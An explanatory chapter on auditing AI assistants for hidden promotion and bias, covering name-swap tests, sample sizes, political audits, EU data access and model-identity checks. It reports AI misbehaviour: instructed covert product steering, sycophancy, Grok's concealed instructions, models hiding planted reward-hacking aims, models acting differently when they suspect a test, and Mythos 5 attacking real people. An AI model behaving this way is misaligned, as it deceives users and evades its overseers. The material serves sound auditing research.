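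Users can test whether a name affects an assistant's advice by swapping it with another. For example, a homeowner could paste in two installers' quotes for different brands of pump, ask which is better, then exchange only the brand names and ask again. The quotes should stay in the same order because models can favour a position on the page. If the assistant recommends the same brand both times, the name is affecting the advice. That could be legitimate, since one brand's pumps may break down more often. Replacing both names with invented ones shows which quote the assistant prefers on the terms alone. For a political question, the user can attribute the same proposal to one party and then to the other. Swapping names can't reveal bias in which products or proposals the assistant mentions.

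The homeowner can ask the same question from a new account, or without signing in, to check whether the advice depends on what the company has stored about them. The question needs to include the same facts about the house each time, because an assistant that remembers the poor insulation has good reason to answer differently. This comparison won't reveal a slant that the company applies to everyone, since it will look the same from every account.

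Finally, the homeowner can ask for the strongest case against the recommended pump and for equally detailed descriptions of two rivals. These requests address the main tactics in the book experiment, which were describing the alternatives thinly and adding caveats about them. A model can argue against anything, so even a fluent objection matters only if it includes a serious drawback that the first answer left out and another source confirms. A weak case against the pump also proves little, because a chatbot instructed to hide its persuasion might leave out the best objections.

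### How random variation misleads

Assistants often give different answers to the same question, so a single comparison can suggest favouritism where none exists. Suppose the two quotes are equally good and an honest assistant picks between them at random. The homeowner asks, swaps the brand names on the quotes and asks again. The assistant will choose the same brand in both chats half the time, by chance.

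Repeating both versions helps:

| Answers to each version | Result that looks like favouritism | How often chance alone produces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The same brand both times | 50% |
| 3 | The same brand all six times | 3% |
| 5 | The same brand at least four times out of five in each version | 7% |
| 5 | The same brand all ten times | 0.2% |

Running many different tests raises the risk of a false alarm again. If each of four tests has a 7% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.93⁴, or about 25%. The homeowner should therefore decide in advance what would count as a suspicious result, and repeat any test that produces one.

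Random variation can also hide real steering, so repeating a question a few times can reveal only strong favouritism. In the book experiment, concealed persuasion raised sponsored choices from 27% to 41%. If an assistant's recommendations shifted by that much, about two answers in five would favour the promoted product instead of about one, too small a difference to notice. An auditor would need about 180 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual significance level.

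### Instructed promotion and low stakes

Salvi and colleagues told the chatbots to promote the sponsored books, so their results show what models can do on request, not how often assistants on the market steer people. Without that instruction, the chatbots described sponsored and other books in almost indistinguishable language. But any shop can give its chatbot the same instruction without customers seeing it.

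The stakes were also low. The books cost between $2.99 and $10, and when participants could exchange their choice for a $1 bonus, more than 60% in every group took the dollar. The researchers also asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. Someone about to spend £9,000 on a heat pump would probably compare several sources, which might expose the slant. But persuasion could also work better on the larger purchase, because few homeowners know what to look for in a heat pump as well as most readers know what they like in a book. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger. Real advertisers could also match products to customers instead of promoting them at random.

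The best evidence that such experiments exaggerate the danger comes from politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot with web search and other common features and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, some participants spent eight weeks with a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used the normal chatbot throughout and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

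| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point (could be chance) | 21 percentage points |

The assistant had few opportunities to persuade. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of the people with the persuasive version never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. But this explains only part of why the effect was so small. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would be 0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations for them, still only about a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. A few passing remarks apparently persuade much less than a discussion of the subject.

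A company could make its assistant steer users more strongly, but users might then notice. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment.

Shopping differs from politics because the customer raises the subject, for example by asking which heat pump to buy. An assistant that covertly promotes a political view has to wait for a relevant conversation. The field experiment is therefore good evidence against the fear that assistants can quietly change everyone's politics, but weaker evidence about paid recommendations.

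### What disclosure achieves

Telling people that an assistant promotes certain products makes more of them notice its bias. In the book experiment, labels and a warning raised the share who reported bias from 22.3% to 39.9%. They had much less effect on what people chose. The share of sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, with an uncertainty range from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4.

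One reason may be that the labels didn't change the chatbot's behaviour. It praised sponsored books and hedged about the others just as much as before, and it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. When the researchers later explained the whole experiment and identified the sponsored books, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking the dollar fell by about five percentage points. It fell just as much among people who had seen the labels, which suggests that they learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

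A warning about a particular reply may work better than a general notice. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, a separate program monitored the chat and warned people when it detected a dark pattern. This cut the share of manipulative suggestions they followed from 71.7% to 53.7%, although they flagged no more replies than before. Neither a briefing beforehand nor warnings that required a written response had a significant effect. Each group had only about 30 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The approach also depends on a second AI system that can recognise manipulation and has no stake in the sale.

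Warnings can also make people resist good arguments. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. They all held a view that most academic economists reject, and ChatGPT had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' position. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. As the title indicates, the perceived bias made ChatGPT less persuasive.

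## Testing an assistant from outside

Detecting weak favouritism takes hundreds or thousands of answers. That is too many for a homeowner to collect by hand, but a program can collect them. An outside audit uses only a system's inputs and outputs, so researchers, journalists and consumer groups can run one without the company's help.

### Designing the test

Suppose a consumer group suspects that an assistant favours one manufacturer, Brand A, when people ask about heat pumps.

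The group first writes down its suspicion as a claim that the results could contradict, such as "the assistant recommends a pump more often when the quote names Brand A". It also settles the questions, the number of answers and the scoring rules before collecting data. Otherwise, a group that tests 20 brands at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

The group then writes pairs of questions that differ in one detail. The method comes from research on discrimination, in which employers received matched job applications under different names. The group can use the homeowner's name-swapping test on two quotes with the same price, efficiency and guarantee, putting each brand first in half of the pairs.

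Choosing a baseline is harder. Invented brand names can work, but an assistant may have good reason to prefer a real brand. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of commercial AI search engines, found that they significantly favoured popular brands. It also notes that well-known brands often have better quality control, so some of that preference may serve customers. Another assistant is also a poor baseline. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini with web search took 0.1% of its citations from social media and forums, compared with 8.5% for AI Overviews. A gap between two assistants therefore doesn't show which of them is slanted, if either is. The cleanest comparison is usually the same assistant with one fact changed.

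The group asks each question many times, in shuffled order. It also varies the account, the place and the language, one at a time. Language alone can matter a lot. In a study by Urman and Makhortykh, Google's chatbot refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) describes a way to test the effect of place. Before the 2024 European elections, 25 bots in five countries all searched at the same moment, so that the effects of breaking news wouldn't be mistaken for a difference between countries.

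What an assistant remembers about a user can change which sources it cites. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, ran 3,000 trials in which six models answered questions about the US midterm elections from fixed search results. Adding a note that the user preferred a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. Such a user may want this. More troubling, a note that the user distrusted mainstream media raised citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 points.

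Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know which version of the question each answer came from. For the heat pumps, a program can replace the brand names with "X" and "Y" before anyone reads the answers. Two people can then score the answers separately and compare their verdicts.

Finally, the group saves every answer with its date, place, exact question and model version. A company can change the model behind a product name without notice. If the group asked all the Brand A questions in March and the rest in April, an update in between could look like favouritism, which is another reason to shuffle the order.

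### The app and the developer channel

Auditors often collect answers through an API, which lets other programs use a model. The API is faster than a website and lets auditors choose the model, but ordinary users never see it. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, sent the same shopping questions to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites and, a fraction of a second later, to their APIs. On average, ChatGPT's website and API shared 12.0% of the domains they cited, and Gemini's shared 14.8%.

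Part of that gap is probably ordinary variation, since an assistant can cite different pages each time. The models may also have differed, because ChatGPT's website doesn't show logged-out users which one they are using. Even so, a clean result from the API is weak evidence about the app. Hagar's trials are even less direct evidence, since they ran commercial models inside an open-source agent that the researcher controlled.

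### How many answers an audit needs

The number of answers depends mostly on the size of the shift. Auditors commonly ask for 5% significance, meaning a false alarm in one test out of 20 when there is no shift, and 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real shift four times out of five. If the assistant recommends the product in a share p₁ of answers to one version and p₂ to the other, each version needs about

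n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. In Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, persuasion raised sponsored choices from about 22% to 61%. A shift that large needs very few answers:

n = 7.85 × (0.172 + 0.238) / 0.39² ≈ 21.2, or 22 after rounding up

| Shift in how often the assistant recommends the product | Answers needed for each version |
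| --- | --- |
| 22% to 61% | 22 |
| 27% to 41% | About 180 |
| 45% to 55% | About 390 |
| 47.5% to 52.5% | About 1,570 |
| 49% to 51% | About 9,800 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes roughly four times as many answers. At one answer every ten seconds, the test in the last row would take a program more than two days.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but repeated answers to the same question are correlated. Twenty-two answers about one pair of quotes can reveal favouritism between those quotes, but not across heat pumps in general. If the group asks 980 questions ten times each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, it needs 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as many answers as the table suggests. New questions usually add more information than further repeats.

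### Slight, rare and targeted steering

No single user can see a shift of two percentage points in an assistant's advice, but if 100 million people follow that advice, the shift changes two million choices. Detecting it also takes a lot of testing.

Rare steering is harder to detect. If an assistant misleads people on one query in 10,000, the spot-check formula shows that an auditor needs about 30,000 random queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misleading answer, and the auditor must still recognise it as misleading.

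Suppose 100 of a million answers are misleading, and the auditor uses a program that recognises 90% of misleading answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The program flags 90 misleading answers and 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. For half of the flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one honest answer in 11,000. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from tests of automated detectors. Some of the detectors learned to recognise a kind of manipulation on one topic but largely failed to recognise it on another, and more capable models didn't solve the problem.

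A rare slant is much easier to find when an auditor knows where to look. If an assistant slants one answer in 10,000, and those answers are always about a certain company, a few dozen questions about that company will expose the slant. People fall back on random sampling when they have no specific suspicion to test.

Even a very large random sample can miss steering aimed at a small group of users. Suppose an assistant raises its recommendations of a product from 22% to 61%, but only for the 1% of users who have just bought a house. Across all users, the rate rises from 22% to 22.39%. An auditor who samples users at random needs about 178,000 answers from each version of the assistant to detect the change. An auditor who thinks to pose as a new house buyer needs only 22. Someone who tests only from a blank account will never see the effect. Such targeting can arise without anyone planning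 it. Srivastav and colleagues cite work by Williams and others in which a model answered most people properly but steered users who seemed vulnerable.

### A political audit

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) tested whether six AI systems treat users differently according to their politics. The study used 7,500 conversations, 50 for each combination of system, topic and type of user. In each conversation, a scripted user chatted about a topic and revealed a view, asked a direct question such as "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for an answer. The scripts differed only in the views the user revealed. Timoneda publicly registered the systems, topics and scoring before collecting the data.

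Two AI models scored the answers. The abortion scale ran from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The two models agreed on 93.9% of classifications. A person also checked 700 answers, and 78% of the scores were within one point. Both scoring models were among the six under test, so Timoneda recalculated the results using each model's scores alone, and the findings held.

| System | Abortion answers that took no position | Average positions when it took one |
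| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | From 4.8 to 8.4, depending on the user |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | From 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | From 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | From 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate, mostly given to strongly conservative users |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

GPT's answers shifted towards the user's views but leaned liberal overall, and strongly conservative users got answers near the middle. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Some of those positions were liberal and others conservative, so the unequal treatment was mainly in how often Claude took a position.

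Timoneda also asked about pineapple on pizza. All six systems shifted their answers towards the user's taste, which suggests that their restraint on abortion comes from how developers built them rather than from an inability to adapt. On climate change, four systems gave sceptics and believers nearly identical answers. Gemma avoided taking a position in about half of its answers to sceptics. Grok scored 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it had no information about the user, but 6.8 for strong sceptics.

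The figures for how far each system moved on abortion are less reliable than the refusal rates, because five of the six systems took so few positions. Claude's figures are based on 65 answers. When Timoneda scored every refusal in the way that would most weaken the pattern, only GPT's result on abortion held. The study also used APIs and locally run models, so the apps may behave differently.

### What counts as a neutral answer

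Auditors often score a refusal as the midpoint of the scale, which makes most of these systems look centrist on abortion. Timoneda objects that three different assistants can all average 5, the midpoint: one that refuses everybody, one that gives everybody a moderate answer, and one that tells each side what it wants to hear. The study therefore counted refusals separately, and included among them answers that described both sides without choosing, which many people would call neutral.

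Developers define neutrality differently. OpenAI's published rules for its models include the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". Anthropic measures even-handedness by giving a model paired requests from opposing sides. According to Timoneda, neither company's document states how a model should treat a user whose politics it has guessed.

An answer that proposes a compromise can still favour one side. On Catalan independence, Timoneda scored "resolve it within the constitutional framework" as leaning towards union with Spain, since Spain's constitution rules out secession. Someone who regards the constitution as the fair starting point would score it differently. On climate change, the study used the scientific consensus as its target instead of the midpoint between evidence and denial, which would be wrong.

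Testing for equal treatment avoids some of this dispute. Auditors who disagree about abortion can still agree that an assistant should be as willing to answer a liberal as a conservative. But this test can't detect a slant that every user receives. To find one, someone has to defend a standard for judging the answers themselves. An audit is more useful if it reports refusals, positions and differences between users separately, so that readers can apply their own standards.

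### Commercial audits

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues audited AI shopping advice using 117 questions that people had typed to chatbots. They asked each question three times on the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, through both APIs and in Google Search, using fresh or logged-out sessions in the Netherlands. When someone asks which phone has the best camera, ChatGPT might reply that its pick is the iPhone 17 Pro Max, while an AI Overview describes the Oppo Find X9 Ultra as widely rated the best.

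| Among answers that named a product | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Called a product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |

For 27% to 40% of the questions, depending on the service, some answers called a product the best and others didn't. ChatGPT and Gemini cited none of the same domains in 76.7% of comparisons. A confident "my pick" may therefore reflect the AI company's house style and the chance results of one search more than the product's merits.

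None of this shows that anyone paid for a recommendation. An auditor could look for evidence of payment by asking the same questions before and after an assistant starts showing ads in a country. Researchers could make this comparison when OpenAI extended ChatGPT's advertising to 31 European markets in August 2026, but only if they had saved answers from before.

In a laboratory study by Wu and colleagues, most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after a soft nudge from the operator. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) revisits that study and tests ways for users to get round the nudge. Asking for a comparison table worked best, cutting sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open models and to zero in two from OpenAI. The homeowner can likewise ask for a table of every suitable pump with its price, efficiency and guarantee. A table can still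 omit a pump, and an operator determined to promote one could tell the model to slant the table as well.

### How known distortions came to light

Most of the well-known cases did not come from formal audits.

| Case | Who noticed | How long it took | How obvious it was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok's instructions to ignore certain sources, February 2025 | Users who asked to see the instructions | Days | Slight in the answers, plain in the instructions |
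| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Users | Days | Blatant |
| Grok on "white genocide", May 2025 | Users of X | Hours | Blatant |
| Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", July 2025 | Users of X | Hours | Blatant |
| Grok's shift to the right, 2025 | Journalists | Months | Slight |
| AI Overviews naming a former German chancellor, September 2025 | A campaign group | Up to four months | Blatant to anyone who follows the news |
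| Grok's change between versions, 2026 | Timoneda | Up to five months | Slight on average |

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later, after users posted examples of absurd praise. Srivastav and colleagues mention that the model endorsed hugging a cactus. OpenAI later explained that its automated tests and a user trial had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The company had full access to the model but still released the update because it wasn't measuring flattery.

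In February 2025, users got Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to reveal an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee and said the company had removed the instruction. When Grok made claims about "white genocide" in May, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. The company then started publishing them. *PoliticsBench* (2026), a test of models' political values, lists the published instructions among its sources. In July, when Grok praised Hitler, outsiders could read a recently added line telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI said the faulty code had been active for 16 hours.

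Grok may appear so often in the table partly because it answers publicly on X, where thousands of people can read the same reply. When a chatbot misleads a homeowner in a private conversation, only the homeowner sees the reply.

The slight changes were noticed because someone had asked the same questions before. Timoneda cites *New York Times* journalists who asked successive versions of Grok the same questions in 2025 and found that the answers had moved to the right. Timoneda compared conversations with Grok 3 from February 2026 and Grok 4.3 from July. With refusals scored as 5, the average on abortion fell only from 5.1 to 4.7. But when Grok 3 took a position with strongly liberal users after being pressed a second time, it averaged 9.2, while Grok 4.3 averaged 3.9 with them. Grok 4.3 still moved towards conservatives. The data can't show whether xAI intended this, and nobody can repeat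 the test on Grok 3 because it is no longer available.

The error in the German case was probably unintentional. *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, by the Berlin-based group AlgorithmWatch, describes several Overviews that still named Olaf Scholz as chancellor months after he had left office. Such Overviews became rarer after AlgorithmWatch complained to the German regulator, but the group can't tell whether its complaint was the reason.

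A list of known distortions can't include any that nobody has noticed. Users caught the blatant cases quickly, but that isn't evidence that they would catch a subtle preference for one brand.

### What stands in an auditor's way

Personalisation limits what an auditor can see, because companies rarely let researchers see or control everything an assistant remembers. Hagar therefore built a separate testing program, but this meant no longer testing the product people use.

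Websites also make automated collection difficult. Xu and colleagues ran their searches from one location in Virginia. When Google asked for proof that a human was searching, their program started again, up to 20 times, rather than trying to get round the test. Google also kept changing the page's code, which made the Overviews harder to find. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recovered a usable Overview from only 134 of 351 searches.

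Terms of service add a legal risk. OpenAI's terms forbid extracting ChatGPT's output automatically, and a company can close the accounts of people who break its rules. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension let volunteers share the political advertisements they saw. A company could also give suspected auditors different answers from those it gives shoppers. It could identify auditors by unusual behavior, such as asking about the same two quotes 9,800 times from one account.

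### Data rights under European law

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, gives researchers some rights against very large services. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT to the search engines the Act covers. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to be added, according to Hajdari (2026) in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, so researchers can't yet use these rights against ChatGPT.

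*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains what the designation will change. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or media pluralism. Under Article 40(12), others, including researchers at nonprofits, can collect whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. That probably won't include other people's conversations, which are private. OpenAI must also publish a register of its advertisements, which would help an auditor match advertisers with recommendations but wouldn't by itself reveal promotion hidden in an ordinary answer.

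It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI reports 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the decision as covering the search function but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Whether the rules cover the homeowner's question about heat pumps might depend on whether ChatGPT searched the web before answering.

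Experience with Google suggests that access will be slow. AlgorithmWatch first requested data on chatbots and elections on 17 February 2024, the day the right was supposed to begin, but the detailed rules took another 20 months. In October 2025, it asked how many people still visit websites after seeing an AI Overview. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch was already using its access, but no findings seem to have appeared. In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) reports on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS and describes the right as helpful but not a perfect solution.

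### Conversations that users donate

Users can give researchers conversations that companies withhold. ChatGPT lets people export their history, and a donated conversation includes the personalised answer that a real person received. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues took their questions from two public collections of chatbot conversations, where they found 2,528 requests for commercial advice. They warn that the users were unusually interested in technology. Donors also have to trust researchers with conversations that may mention their health, money or family.

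An auditor needs many donated conversations to study one subject. By one measurement from 2025, users ask for product or service recommendations in about 2% of ChatGPT conversations. At that rate, an auditor would need about 1,100 donated conversations to collect 22 that include such requests, and about 490,000 to collect 9,800.

Donated conversations also lack a comparison. Volunteers can supply one by asking a set question from their own accounts, so that the answers reflect what the assistant knows about real customers. The consumer group could recruit 780 people and randomly give half of them the quotes with Brand A's name on the first pump, and the other half the same quotes with the names swapped. Each person would ask once and send in the reply. With about 390 answers to each version, the group would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 45% to 55%. However, if the assistant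 steered one user in a hundred, only about eight volunteers would be affected.

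## Examining the model itself and confirming that it is the one in use

The consumer group's 780 volunteers would miss a preference that affects one user in a hundred, but the company that runs the assistant might find it in an afternoon by searching its own records. An inside audit gives an outsider some of that access, so the auditor can look for the cause of a slant instead of waiting for it to show up in answers. But the results apply only to the model the auditor examined, so someone also has to confirm that customers get that model with the same instructions.

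### What inside access adds

Suppose the maker of Brand A heat pumps pays an AI company to recommend them to people who have just bought a house. An auditor could look for evidence of this in several places.

| Material | What the auditor could find | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System instructions, the standing text that a company puts before every conversation | A line that favours Brand A | A preference that came from training |
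| Training data | Example conversations that praise Brand A | An aim that no single example states |
| Weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts | Slanted answers from a private copy of the model | Anything the company adds outside the model |
| Internal activity, the numbers the model computes while answering | Signs that a recent house purchase affects the choice of pump | Signs the auditor doesn't recognise |
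| Logs of real conversations | How often new house buyers got Brand A, compared with everyone else | Promotion that every user receives |

Logs would be most useful for detecting targeted steering, since a million logged questions about heat pumps might include 10,000 from new house buyers. An auditor who has the weights can ask any number of questions without the company seeing them, so the company can't recognise an audit and change the answers.

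An agent's logs also record its actions and its written reasoning, and developers often have another AI system review them. That review may be getting less reliable. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models before release, report that many of the properties the review depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

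### Searching for a planted aim

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether inside access to a model helps people discover a hidden aim. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring systems that developers use in training, and to conceal that it did so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what to look for. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not.

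The result suggests that access to the weights and training data helps, but it comes from only four teams and can't show which mattered more. The same people can't repeat the test, because they now know the answer.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator that starts afresh on each attempt. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in four models trained in different ways, making 56 models. The investigator questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another AI model judged whether any guess was right. They tested each tool in 896 attempts, 16 on each model.

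| What the investigator could use besides ordinary chat | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a second AI writing many openings | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a second AI's help | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's reply, with a second AI's help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the second AI | 34.5% to 35.0% |
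| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without reading the model's internal activity, but they require more control over its input than a chat app allows. A consumer group that can only type into a website couldn't use them.

The 58.0% is an average of two very different results. In half of the models, the researchers had planted the behaviour through documents describing it, and the best tool succeeded in about 85% of attempts. In the other half, they had used example conversations, and the average implies a success rate of only about 31%. Training the models not to disclose their behaviour also lowered the success rate.

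Repeating an audit helps less than it would if the attempts were independent, because audits tend to miss the same behaviours each time. If each attempt with ordinary chat had an independent 35.5% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 73% of the time. But ordinary chat revealed an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, and a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64.

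Allowing ten guesses makes the test easier than a real investigation, where a regulator could hardly accuse a company of ten things in the hope that one was true. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the results also don't show how often the investigator would wrongly accuse a model without one. The main targets were versions of Llama 3.3 70B and the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, both small models by late-2026 standards. Using stronger models might change the results in either direction, because the investigator could find more and the target could hide more.

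### Why reading internal activity helped less

Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the investigator five tools that read or alter a model's internal activity. One was a sparse autoencoder, a program that splits the activity into separate features and gives each a readable label. It helped with a model that was sceptical about AI regulation. Using ordinary chat, the investigator found the scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts. With the autoencoder, labels about AI governance and criticism of government suggested what to ask about, and the investigator succeeded in 8 of 16. With each of two question-based tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

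Internal readings are long, noisy and indirect. A label can show that a subject is active in the model, but not how the model will act on it, so the investigator still has to form a guess and test it in conversation. A good opening to that conversation can get the model to display or describe the behaviour.

The investigator often failed to use even useful evidence. In two thirds of the attempts where it could have the model continue plain text but had no second AI to help, it never did so. When it could write the first words of a reply, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway. In one case, the model's hidden behaviour was to cheat on programming tests by writing in the expected answers. The labels pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

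Some tools also misled the investigator. Pushing a model's activity towards honesty worked worse than using no tool at all, because the model often reported faults it didn't have and the investigator wasted time on them.

The behaviour most like targeted promotion was one that models showed only to Anthropic researchers. The investigator rarely found it through ordinary chat, and tools that used the model's internal activity didn't help. It succeeded when it had the model write users' messages. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different companies. It succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one of the four models with this behaviour, and in 14 of 16 on another. An auditor who hadn't thought of posing as a new house buyer might likewise get the idea from user messages the model writes.

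Unlike Marks's three successful teams, AuditBench's investigator did not have the training data. AuditBench's results are therefore evidence against relying on today's tools for reading a model's internal activity, but not against inside access in general.

### When a model suspects a test

Models often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility in 96% of cases in one evaluation.

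This makes good behaviour in an audit weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. In the worst case, a model promotes a product only when it doesn't suspect a test. If it suspects one 96% of the time during the audit, promotion that raises sales from 22% to 61% among customers would raise them only from 22% to 23.6% in the audit. To detect the effect, the auditor would need about 11,300 answers from each version instead of 22.

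Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves like that. For its own audits, Anthropic had an investigator use tools for reading the model's internal activity to look for signs that it recognised a test. In 43% of transcripts, those signs were connected to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the model's behaviour changed as a result, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how far to discount a clean result.

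In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When the researchers recreated the test in simulations, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

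### What can change after the audit

Suppose an auditor examines the heat pump assistant in March and finds nothing wrong. In June, the company adds an instruction for the model to mention Brand A first. It could also change retrieval to return Brand A's website more often, rank those pages higher, or insert a paid recommendation after the model has finished writing. In each case, customers get slanted advice even though the model's weights haven't changed since the audit.

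Grok's three incidents in 2025 all came from changed instructions. An audit of its weights the week before would have missed them.

The company can also change the model. Large models are expensive to run, so it might use a cheaper one at busy times, or a compressed copy that stores each weight with less precision. The risk is greater when a shop buys access through a reseller. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 model services from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84% right through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. These identity checks are probabilistic, so a failure is strong evidence of a substitute but not proof. A reseller could also switch models after passing a check.

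### Testing whether two services run the same model

An auditor can compare a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, took 25 short passages from Wikipedia, asked each service to continue them, and collected an average of ten replies to each passage. For every pair of replies to the same passage, they counted how many positions contained the same token. Then they calculated a distance between services A and B:

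distance = average matches within A + average matches within B − 2 × average matches between A and B

Suppose two replies from the same service match in 20 positions on average. If replies from different services also match in 20, the distance is 20 + 20 − 40 = 0. If they match in only 14, it is 20 + 20 − 28 = 12. To test whether chance could explain a distance of 12, the auditor repeatedly shuffles all the replies into two random piles and recalculates the distance each time. If random piles are almost never that far apart, the services probably differ.

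In trials with compressed and watermarked copies of five models, the test detected the typical alteration 77.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. At the significance level they used, they would expect fewer than one such result by chance. Some services were as far from Meta's version as a different model would be. A difference doesn't prove dishonesty, since compression is a common way to save money, but only two of the nine companies had disclosed any such change. The paper discloses that one of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed.

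A company can evade the test by substituting another model for only some requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that the test did no better than chance when a fifth of the replies came from a compressed copy of the model. A company could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Asking the assistant which model it is doesn't work either, because a single line of instructions can make it give the name of another company's model.

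*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for partial substitution. It runs each reply through the claimed model and measures how surprising the words are to that model:

score = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

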